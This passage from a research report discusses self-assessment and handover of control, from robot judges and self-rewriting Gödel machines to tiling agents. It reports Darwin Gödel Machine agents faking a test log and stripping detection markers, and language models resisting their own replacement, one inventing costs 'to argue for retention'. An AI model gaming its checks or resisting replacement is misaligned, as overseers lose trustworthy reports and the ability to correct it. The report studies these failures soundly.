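A switching penalty of 0.02 was best in all four games, but Harb and colleagues note that the right penalty depends on the size of a game's rewards. They also tried a version that accounted for the penalties of future switches, and its results were more erratic. In Hero, it scored 0 with a penalty of 0.005 and 19,745 with a penalty of 0.03.

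Harutyunyan and colleagues avoided this sensitivity by giving the stopping rule a separate objective. The option's policy still learns from reward, but its termination condition learns to make the option's end point as predictable as possible, as measured by entropy. An option that always ends at the same doorway has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that is equally likely to end in any of eight places has an entropy of 3 bits.

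Noisy value estimates can no longer make an option stop too soon. But the availability of a better option doesn't make it stop either, so this remedy is more suitable for building reusable skills than for escaping a failing controller.

### When to call for help

A controller can also stop because it is likely to fail and a more capable one is available. Let q be its chance of success alone and h the chance of success with help. If failure costs C and help costs H, the expected cost of continuing alone is (1 − q) × C, and the expected cost of calling for help is H + (1 − h) × C. The controller should therefore call for help when

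q < h − H/C

Suppose failure carries a loss of 10, getting help carries a loss of 2, and the helper succeeds 95% of the time. Continuing alone is better only if the controller's chance of success is above 0.95 − 2/10 = 0.75. With a 90% chance, continuing alone has an expected loss of 1, compared with 2.5 for getting help. With a 60% chance, it has an expected loss of 4. If the controller's chance is really 60% but it estimates 85%, it will continue alone, and its expected loss will be 1.5 higher than if it had gotten help.

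The rule works well only if the controller's estimates are calibrated, meaning that it succeeds in about 80% of the cases where it estimates an 80% chance of success, and likewise for other estimates. Calibration isn't enough, though, because a controller that succeeds 60% of the time and always estimates 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't show which tasks need help.

### Judgment-in-the-Loop

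The robot controller described at the start of the report is part of Judgment-in-the-Loop, a system by Li and colleagues. They froze the fast network, then added a "judgment token" that estimates the network's chance of success. The network can't read the token, so adding it doesn't change the robot's movements. Each estimate takes 1.6 milliseconds.

The main test used 50 simulated two-armed tasks. A network called Fast-WAM succeeded 77.8% of the time in scenes like those it had trained on, but only 1.9% in randomised scenes. The researchers set the threshold so that the GPT-6 Astra agent handled 30% of the bursts of movement, rather than deriving it from the harm of failure and the burden of getting help. In the table, conditions are hard if Fast-WAM alone succeeded less than 40% of the time, and mastered if it succeeded at least 75% of the time.

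| Controller | Astra's share | Success overall | Hard | Mastered | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM alone | 0% | 39.8% | 3.1% | 90.8% | 16.8 s |
| Best competing method | 30% | 65.1% | 45.3% | 92.1% | 34.9 s |
| Judgment-in-the-Loop | 30% | 74.5% | 60.2% | 93.6% | 31.4 s |
| Astra alone | 100% | 88.4% | 82.4% | 96.5% | 94.6 s |
| Fast-WAM after training on takeovers | 0% | 63.4% | 42.4% | 90.4% | 17.3 s |

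On a physical robot, calls to Astra raised Fast-WAM's success rate from 44% to 82% over 150 trials, compared with 89.3% for Astra alone. With Kairos, a stronger fast network, the combined system succeeded in 89.8% of the simulated trials, slightly more than Astra alone.

The token's estimates differed from actual success rates by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 16.4 for the next-best monitor. A judge could do fairly well on these tasks just by recognising randomised scenes. A stricter test used 1,000 pairs of movements that the network had proposed from the same starting point, where one led to success and the other to failure. The token rated the successful movement higher in 86.7% of pairs.

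### Learning from the takeovers

Li and colleagues then used Astra's successful takeovers to train a second copy of the part of the network that chooses movements. To preserve existing skills, they mixed in the original network's successes and some of its earlier training data. The new copy took over only when the original network's confidence was low. The last row of the table shows this setup, which needed no calls to Astra.

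The takeovers were more useful than ordinary demonstrations. Replacing them with the same amount of data from complete runs by Astra lowered overall success from 63.4% to 54.3%. Complete runs contain many easy steps and fewer of the awkward situations that the fast network ends up in.

Using the new copy all the time raised success by 42.7 percentage points in hard conditions but lowered it by 24.6 points in mastered ones. Li and colleagues explain this with a formula for the change in success where the original network has a success rate of p:

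change = (1 − α) × (c − p)

Here c is the success rate of the behaviour learned from takeovers, and α is how much of the old behaviour remains. The new copy helps when p is below c and does harm when p is above c, so the system should choose between the two networks according to confidence.

The results fit the shape of this formula, with c at about 0.59 and α at about 0.23. But the theory equates α with the share of training data meant to preserve old skills, which was 0.75. An α of 0.75 would limit any gain to 25 points, and the observed gain was 42.7. The formula therefore describes the trade-off reasonably well but does not reliably predict its size from the training mix.

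### Can language models predict their own success?

Language models can estimate their chance of success in words, without an added token. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to do this for 93 real programming problems from open-source projects. The models also predicted how many tokens they would use, which largely determines the cost.

| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | Predicted tokens | Actual tokens |
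|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

Only the two Claude models had a better Brier score than a forecast that gave every task the same average chance of success. Newer models have replaced all six, so these figures may not apply to current ones.

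Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated auctions in which each model offered to do a task for a price. They calculated the lowest price at which the model would expect to break even, given a $2 penalty for failure:

price = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success. The model won the task if this price was below a random limit between $0 and $1. Ignoring token costs, a prediction of 92.9% gives a price of $0.15, while a prediction of 63.2% gives $1.16, which is too high to win. Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although the two had solved the same number of tasks. Gemini also made the largest profit, partly because the cautious models lost so many auctions for tasks they could have solved.

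In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, Krishnan and Fradkin next gave each model a summary of its past success rate and usual prediction errors. The average predicted success rate rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%, but average profit per task hardly changed, from $0.085 to $0.082. They explain that the summary improved the models' average predictions without telling them enough about which tasks they would fail.

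A third party was not clearly better at assigning the work than a market based on the models' own bids. In a separate test, GPT-5.2-pro chose which model should attempt each of 50 tasks, and the chosen models solved 27. With the market, the models solved 29 in one run and 23 in another, so the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

### Confident errors

A controller that calls for help only when its confidence is low won't call when it is wrongly confident. Suppose it faces 1,000 tasks and calls for help when it estimates its chance of success at below 75%. Its estimate is 95% on 700 tasks and 40% on the other 300. If both estimates are calibrated, then working alone, it would fail 35 tasks in the first group and 180 in the second, so it would call for help on 84% of the tasks it would otherwise fail.

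Now suppose 100 of the 700 tasks are unfamiliar, and the controller's real chance of success on those is only 20%. It would fail 110 of the tasks it was confident about, and it would call for help on only 62% of the tasks it would otherwise fail. Raising the threshold to 90% wouldn't catch the unfamiliar tasks. The threshold would have to be above 95%, and the controller would then call for help on every task.

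Even the well-calibrated robot missed some failures. Li and colleagues ran Fast-WAM alone 5,000 times with a threshold chosen to cause false alarms in about 15% of successful runs. Of the 3,008 failed runs, about 415 (13.8%) would never have triggered a call. An external monitor using a separate vision-language model missed 38.1%, so outside judgment isn't necessarily better. Using both could catch more failures if they tend to miss different ones, but it would also cause more false alarms.

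Confident errors are also hard to correct through takeovers. Astra never takes over in a run where confidence stays high, so that run gives no example of how to avoid the error. Two more rounds of training raised Fast-WAM's success rate without calls from 63.4% to only 66.6%, and Li and colleagues attribute the slowdown partly to failures the original judge misses.

The judge can learn from confident errors because its training includes complete runs in which nobody intervened. A system could keep collecting such evidence by checking a random sample of confident runs. It could also impose a time limit, which Sutton and colleagues allow as part of an option's stopping rule. A time limit would end a stuck run however confident the controller was, but it wouldn't catch a quick mistake.

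Neither an accurate self-estimate nor a time limit is enough in the running example. When the agent uses A, it correctly predicts that playing safe will yield 0.5. Its confidence is justified, so it has no reason to call for help. If a time limit forced it to choose again, it would choose the safe action.

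## Programs and language models that judge a permanent successor

The robot and its slower partner can exchange control many times, so a bad handover lasts only until the next one. A program that rewrites its own code may delete the part that approved the change, leaving nothing that could reverse a mistake. One response is to require much stronger evidence before the change, ideally a mathematical proof.

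### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with two parts that share the computer's time. One part interacts with the environment and could be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for proofs, using axioms that describe the computer, the program's own initial code, the rewards and costs of its actions, and whatever its designers know about the environment.

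The searcher produces candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite as soon as it has proved that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

Here u is utility, typically the expected total of future rewards, and computing time counts against it. The rewrite can change any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

Under this rule, the machine takes the first rewrite that passes. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem shows that this isn't short-sighted, because the value of "keep searching" already includes every rewrite that the searcher might find later. The machine therefore can't prove the inequality if waiting would be better.

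Suppose the machine has 100 hours left and earns 1 unit an hour. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 units an hour but delete the searcher, for a total of 200. If it searched for another ten hours, it would earn 10 units during the search and then find a rewrite that earns 3 an hour, which would bring in 270 over the remaining 90 hours, for a total of 280. Switching now would earn less than waiting, so the inequality is false and the machine waits. If the first rewrite kept the searcher, the machine could adopt both in turn, earning 20 units in the first ten hours and 270 in the rest, for a total of 290, so it should accept the first one now.

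The theorem is relative to the utility function, the axioms and the initial proof searcher. It assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. Schmidhuber mentions that where one simple action earns the most, the machine may delete its proof searcher and just repeat that action. If the agent in the running example had model A as an axiom, playing safe would be such an action, and the agent could prove that it should delete its searcher and play safe forever. If model B is correct, the agent would then lose 0.2 a round and could not undo the deletion.

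Less dogmatic axioms avoid this. If they gave B a probability of 0.1 and 1,000 rounds were left, trying the risky action ten times would have an expected loss of 1.8 from the possibility that A is correct, and an expected gain of almost 20 from discovering that B is correct. The machine could then prove that it should adopt a rewrite that runs the experiment.

To find proofs, Schmidhuber's initial searcher divides its time among proof-generating programs, giving longer programs less. With ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber proves that this search is of the optimal order, meaning that it is slower than the best proof-generating program by at most a constant factor. If the best program has 20 instructions, however, that constant could be around 10²⁰.

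Some useful rewrites also have no proof of their usefulness, so the machine must ignore them. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much about such cases either. But he seems to overlook that people often adopt an improvement after seeing it work, even when they can't derive its value from axioms.

### Löb's theorem

Another difficulty arises when the successor will also act on proofs. The original program might try to justify the successor by reasoning that whatever the successor proves is true, so whatever it does will be right. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to this reasoning.

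Let T be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □P mean that T can prove P. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, state the theorem as

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if T can prove that P is true whenever P is provable in T, then T can prove P. The theorem therefore implies that T can prove this about its own proofs only for statements it can prove anyway, even though it seems harmless for T to do so for every P.

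The argument uses a sentence S that refers to itself and amounts to "if T can prove S, then P".

1. Suppose T can prove S. Then T can prove "if T can prove S, then P", because that is what S amounts to.
2. T can also check its proof of S, so it can prove that it can prove S. Together with step 1, this gives a proof of P.
3. T can follow this reasoning itself, so it proves that if S is provable, P is provable.
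4. By assumption, T proves that if P is provable, P is true. It therefore proves that if S is provable, P is true.
5. That conclusion is S, so T has now proved S. By step 4, it can also prove P.

If P is "0 = 1", the theorem implies that a consistent T can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this to self-modifying agents in 2013. Suppose an agent builds a successor only if it can prove in T that doing so will achieve a goal G. The successor will take an action b only if it can prove in T that b achieves G. The first agent can't predict which action the successor will choose, so it needs to prove, for every possible b:

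□(b achieves G) → (b achieves G)

But by Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action achieves G, including disastrous ones, so T would be useless for choosing actions.

The first agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable, T₂ be T₁ plus an axiom that T₁'s proofs are reliable, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, but after ten handovers the agent in control uses T and can't approve another successor in this way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) calls this declining sequence the Löbian obstacle.

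The obstacle arises when the original agent has to approve a successor's actions in general, rather than one at a time. If the successor presents a proof for one particular action, the original can check that proof and accept it. But a successor is most useful when it can work out things that the original can't foresee. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call the requirement to allow for such successors the Vingean principle.

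It might affect the Gödel machine even in simple cases. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. Finding proofs sooner is valuable only if acting on them is a good idea, and the machine can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. It would need some other argument to justify the rewrite, such as that the time saved is useful for something else.

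### A proof that makes itself true

Löb's theorem can also make an agent reject a better option. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a program can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof about how much it would get in each case. If it finds one showing that $5 is the better choice, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If the program found a proof of P, it would take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and the second half would be true as well, because in ordinary logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, P is provable, so a program that searches long enough takes the $5.

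This is a logical version of lock-in. The program never takes the $10, so it never gets a result that shows its low estimate was wrong. More reasoning doesn't help, because the program's own reasoning produced the proof.

### Weaker forms of trust

Some answers to the Löbian obstacle restrict the successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. The first agent then has to accept particular results instead of certifying everything the second agent might do. A self-modifying program could get a similar effect by limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite, but under either restriction the better reasoner never takes control.

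Other approaches change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent if agents can form self-referential sentences like S. It presents two replacement logics designed to avoid this inconsistency.

A third approach uses probabilities instead of certainty. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) constructed an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. They treat each probability as a market price. If the algorithm gives a statement a probability of 0.6, a trader can buy or sell a share in it for 60 cents, and the share pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm must set prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

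Many good properties follow from this requirement. If nobody can predict the distant digits of π efficiently, the algorithm learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. It also learns to assign a probability approaching 1 that ever longer searches for a contradiction in its own axioms of arithmetic will each fail, but its probability that arithmetic is consistent in general never reaches 1.

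The algorithm extends similar trust to its later self. On average, it doesn't expect its probabilities to move in any particular direction. It might give a statement 0.5 today because it thinks that after more computation it is equally likely to give 0.9 or 0.1. It also has a self-trust property, which is roughly

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≥ p

So if it supposes that its later self will assign φ a probability above 0.9, it now assigns φ a probability of at least about 0.9. This is close to the trust that the Löbian obstacle ruled out, but it holds only approximately and in the long run.

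*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) adds that the present self can access the later self's beliefs only with limited precision. This matters for sentences such as "my later probability for this sentence will be at most 0.5". If the later probability were above 0.5, the sentence would be false, so exact self-trust would require giving a false sentence a probability of at least 0.5. The later probability instead settles so close to 0.5 that a slightly imprecise test can't determine whether it is above 0.5.

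Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses computation inefficiently, its early beliefs may be poor, and it doesn't make decisions. Its self-trust also covers only later stages of the same algorithm, but a successor may be a different program. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski is now studying when one logical inductor should trust another, where one represents human scientific progress and the other represents AI progress.

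### Trust between decision-makers

In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport moved from beliefs to decisions. In their terms, an agent trusts its later self if it doesn't prefer to modify that self. A design "tiles" if this trust continues from one moment to the next.

In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the action that it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. In the first version of the theory, the agent chooses each response separately, which can fail. Suppose an agent must press a red or green button twice, and an experimenter erases its memory of the first choice before the second. The agent gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that its other choice is red, then red is worth $4 and green $2, so it presses red. It would do better to modify itself so that it made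 both choices together.

Their main theorem excludes such coordination problems and gives conditions under which the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The idea is that forcing a later self to take a particular action can't be better than letting it choose, provided it will choose well. The agent needs to know which rule the later self will follow, but not what it will choose.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Each modification can change only one response, and the environment can't reward or punish the agent for how it thinks. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available action, without knowing which action is best. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

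*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If the agent underestimates the value of its later choice by at most 0.03, then forcing an action can look at most 0.03 better than leaving the choice open. The error doesn't grow, but it has to shrink towards zero with learning for the agent to eventually trust itself fully.

Demski and colleagues think that more realistic theorems will still have to restrict permanent changes, because an agent never sees all the consequences of such a change in any finite time. The agent therefore has no completed runs of a permanent handover to learn from, whereas the robot's judge had thousands of completed runs.

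### Whether to change goals

A successor may also have different goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models an agent whose every action has two parts, one that affects the environment and one that sets the agent's next policy or utility function. Whether the agent favours a new utility function depends on which one it uses to evaluate the future.

Suppose the agent in the running example knows that p = 0.3 and can adopt a new utility function that scores every round 1, whatever happens. After the change, it would have no reason to prefer either action. If it chose at random, it would average (0.5 + 0.3)/2 = 0.4 a round under its original utility function.

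| How the agent scores future rounds | Keep the old goal | Adopt the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have then | 0.5 | 1 |
| By its present function, ignoring that its behaviour will change | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| By its present function, allowing for the change in behaviour | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The first agent adopts the new goal, the second is indifferent and might adopt it by accident, and only the third has a reason to refuse it.

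*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent of the third kind won't change its utility function, assuming it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Similarly, the Gödel machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better according to the old one.

This is good only if the original goal was right. If every replacement is judged by the goal's own standard, the goal is in much the same position as a method that recommends itself, and a designer's mistake would be protected just as much as what the designer intended. This leaves the problem of how to build a successor that accepts or even helps with later corrections, which Demski and Garrabrant list as open.

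### Separating the judge from the actor

It might help to split the agent into one part that aims only at accurate beliefs and another that acts on them. The acting part then couldn't adjust the beliefs in its own favour.

Demski has doubts about this arrangement because he sees an agent that chooses actions to maximise utility but beliefs to maximise accuracy as two agents with different aims. He suspects that a design whose beliefs need protection from its own goals won't tile, because the acting part might prefer to remove the protection. One reply is that people use pocket calculators without sharing any goals with them. An agent could likewise want its beliefs to be accurate because accurate beliefs are useful.

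Completely separating the judge from the acting part of the agent is impractical, because which questions deserve computation depends on the agent's goals. This influence gives the acting part some opportunity to distort the judge. Giving the judge access to the acting part's plans is a partial safeguard, since it can then account for attempts to mislead it. In theory, a logical inductor can do this as long as nobody tampers with its hardware or inputs.

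Separation also doesn't help an honest judge if the acting part never tries the risky action.

### From proof to testing

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented in 2025, replaces Schmidhuber's proof with a test. It consists of coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent is a program built around the same language model, which doesn't change. The system keeps an archive of agents and repeats these steps:

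1. It picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A language model reads the records of the parent's work and proposes an improvement, which the parent makes in a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, up from 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to generate several solutions and choose between them.

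The archive makes replacement less permanent because the system can go back to an earlier agent. A bad rewrite therefore does little damage, and one that looks bad at first can still have good descendants. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the system improved much less.

The parent writes its successor but doesn't decide whether to keep it, since it doesn't control the tests or the rules for the archive. This avoids the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, because nobody needs to prove that the successor's reasoning is sound. But any flaw in the test affects which successors the system keeps. One problem is that scores depend partly on luck. A score of 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the top scorer among many agents probably owes its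 score partly to luck.

Agents can also game their evaluations. In one case, an agent produced a fake log showing that it had run its tests and passed them. The researchers then used the system to reduce such fabrications, which they detected using special markers in the agent's output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. The researchers could trace the change because the archive recorded it.

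A good score on programming problems also doesn't guarantee that an agent is good at improving itself. Later in 2025, a group that includes Schmidhuber addressed this with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the results of its descendants. Suppose one agent scores 50% and its descendants average 40%, while another scores 45% and its descendants average 55%. The Darwin version would tend to favour the first as a parent, and the Huxley version would favour the second. The Huxley version found better agents with less computation. Its standard is closer to the original Gödel machine's, which also counts later rewrites, but the Huxley version estimates their value from tests.

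### Language models as judges of their own work

Sometimes the judge is a language model giving an opinion. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models used as graders tend to prefer their own text over text by other models or people. Training a model to recognise its own writing better strengthened this preference, which suggests that recognition contributes to it.

Some self-preference may be justified, since a strong model's answers are often better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 on problems with verifiable answers. Stronger models were often right to prefer their own answers, but they also tended to prefer them when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before grading reduced this error.

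### The same upgrade from both sides

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tested how models decide whether an AI system should be replaced. Each of their 1,000 scenarios gives the scores of an installed system and a possible replacement on three to five benchmarks. The replacement's average score is always higher, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model judges every scenario twice, once when told it is the installed system and once when told it is the replacement.

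The scores are the same both times, so the recommendation should be too. The researchers' main measure is how often a model recommends keeping the old system when it has the role of that system, and switching when it has the role of the replacement. Of the 23 models, 13 did this in more than 40% of scenarios. These are the full results for five of them:

| Model | Favours its own role both times | Favours the other side both times | Switches in both roles | Keeps the old system in both roles |
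|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 77.0% | 0.0% | 22.8% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 76.6% | 0.1% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 54.8% | 0.9% | 41.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 33.2% | 1.0% | 63.3% | 2.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.7% | 23.7% | 66.3% | 6.3% |

Random answers would put 25% in every column, so they can't explain the first four rows, where models almost never favoured the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned towards the other side: it recommended keeping the old system in 10% of scenarios when it had that system's role, and in 30% when it had the replacement's.

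The bias was greatest when the replacement was only slightly better. In one example, a model wrote in its reasoning that the replacement scored higher on all four benchmarks. It then wrote that it would mention stability and integration costs "to argue for retention", though neither was in the prompt.

Switching a company's software has costs that justify some reluctance, but those costs are the same whichever role the model has. When models were asked to compare the two systems as an outsider, they also often kept the old system if the difference in score was small. Over all the scenarios, Qwen3-30B-Instruct agreed with its own outside verdict about 86% of the time as the replacement but only 32% of the time as the installed system. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 81% and 51%. Most of the distortion in these models therefore came from the installed role.

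### Self-preservation or role-play?

Migliarini and colleagues call the effect self-preservation bias, but acknowledge that they measured choices, not motives. A simpler explanation is that the models were playing a part. The main experiment gave each model an identity and a set of invented scores, so the "self" it defended was a character in the prompt. A model that has learned to speak for any role it is given would produce the same results. Some questions, such as whether the company should "keep using you", may also have encouraged models to answer in their own favor.

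The effects of rewording the prompt fit either explanation:

| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The other system is a competitor | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The new system is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| Put the company's utility before your own interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

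Each percentage is the share of scenarios in which the model favoured its own role both times. The Thinking model's baseline varied by about 15 points between runs, so its smaller changes mean little. The Instruct model still favoured its own role in nearly a third of scenarios after being explicitly told to accept replacement. Migliarini and colleagues take this as evidence of a persistent drive, but it could also be a failure to follow one instruction when another part of the prompt conflicts with it.

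More reasoning reduced the bias. For gpt-oss-20b, the rate fell from 69.8% with low reasoning effort to 37.9% with high effort. Longer reasoning may help a model separate the comparison from its role, or may help it recognise that it is being tested. To check the second possibility, the researchers altered the internal activity of another model, Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B. Suppressing activity linked to recognising a test barely changed the model's rate, from 56.7% to 56.2%, while strengthening that activity lowered the rate to 39.9%. Awareness of a test can therefore reduce the bias, but there is no sign that it was already doing so in this model.

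The researchers also ran a more realistic comparison in which models kept their own names and saw published benchmark results. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had stronger results than Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 also favoured its successor, GPT-5.2, over models from other companies. These choices look more like a preference for the model's own product family than for staying in control, and they could come from what the models had learned about those families.

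Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted nearly every challenger, including GPT-5, which scored lower on a test of scientific knowledge (68.6% against Claude's 83.4%). A model can therefore avoid self-preservation by deferring too readily. Migliarini and colleagues warn against training models to do well on their measure, because this could hide self-preservation bias without removing its cause.

An assigned role can reverse a model's answer, and for someone using the model to make an upgrade decision, that matters more than the motive. An easy precaution is to ask the model in both roles and ignore its verdict if it changes. With gpt-oss-20b, this would leave a usable answer in only 44% of the scenarios. The others would need a different judge or a direct trial of the two systems.
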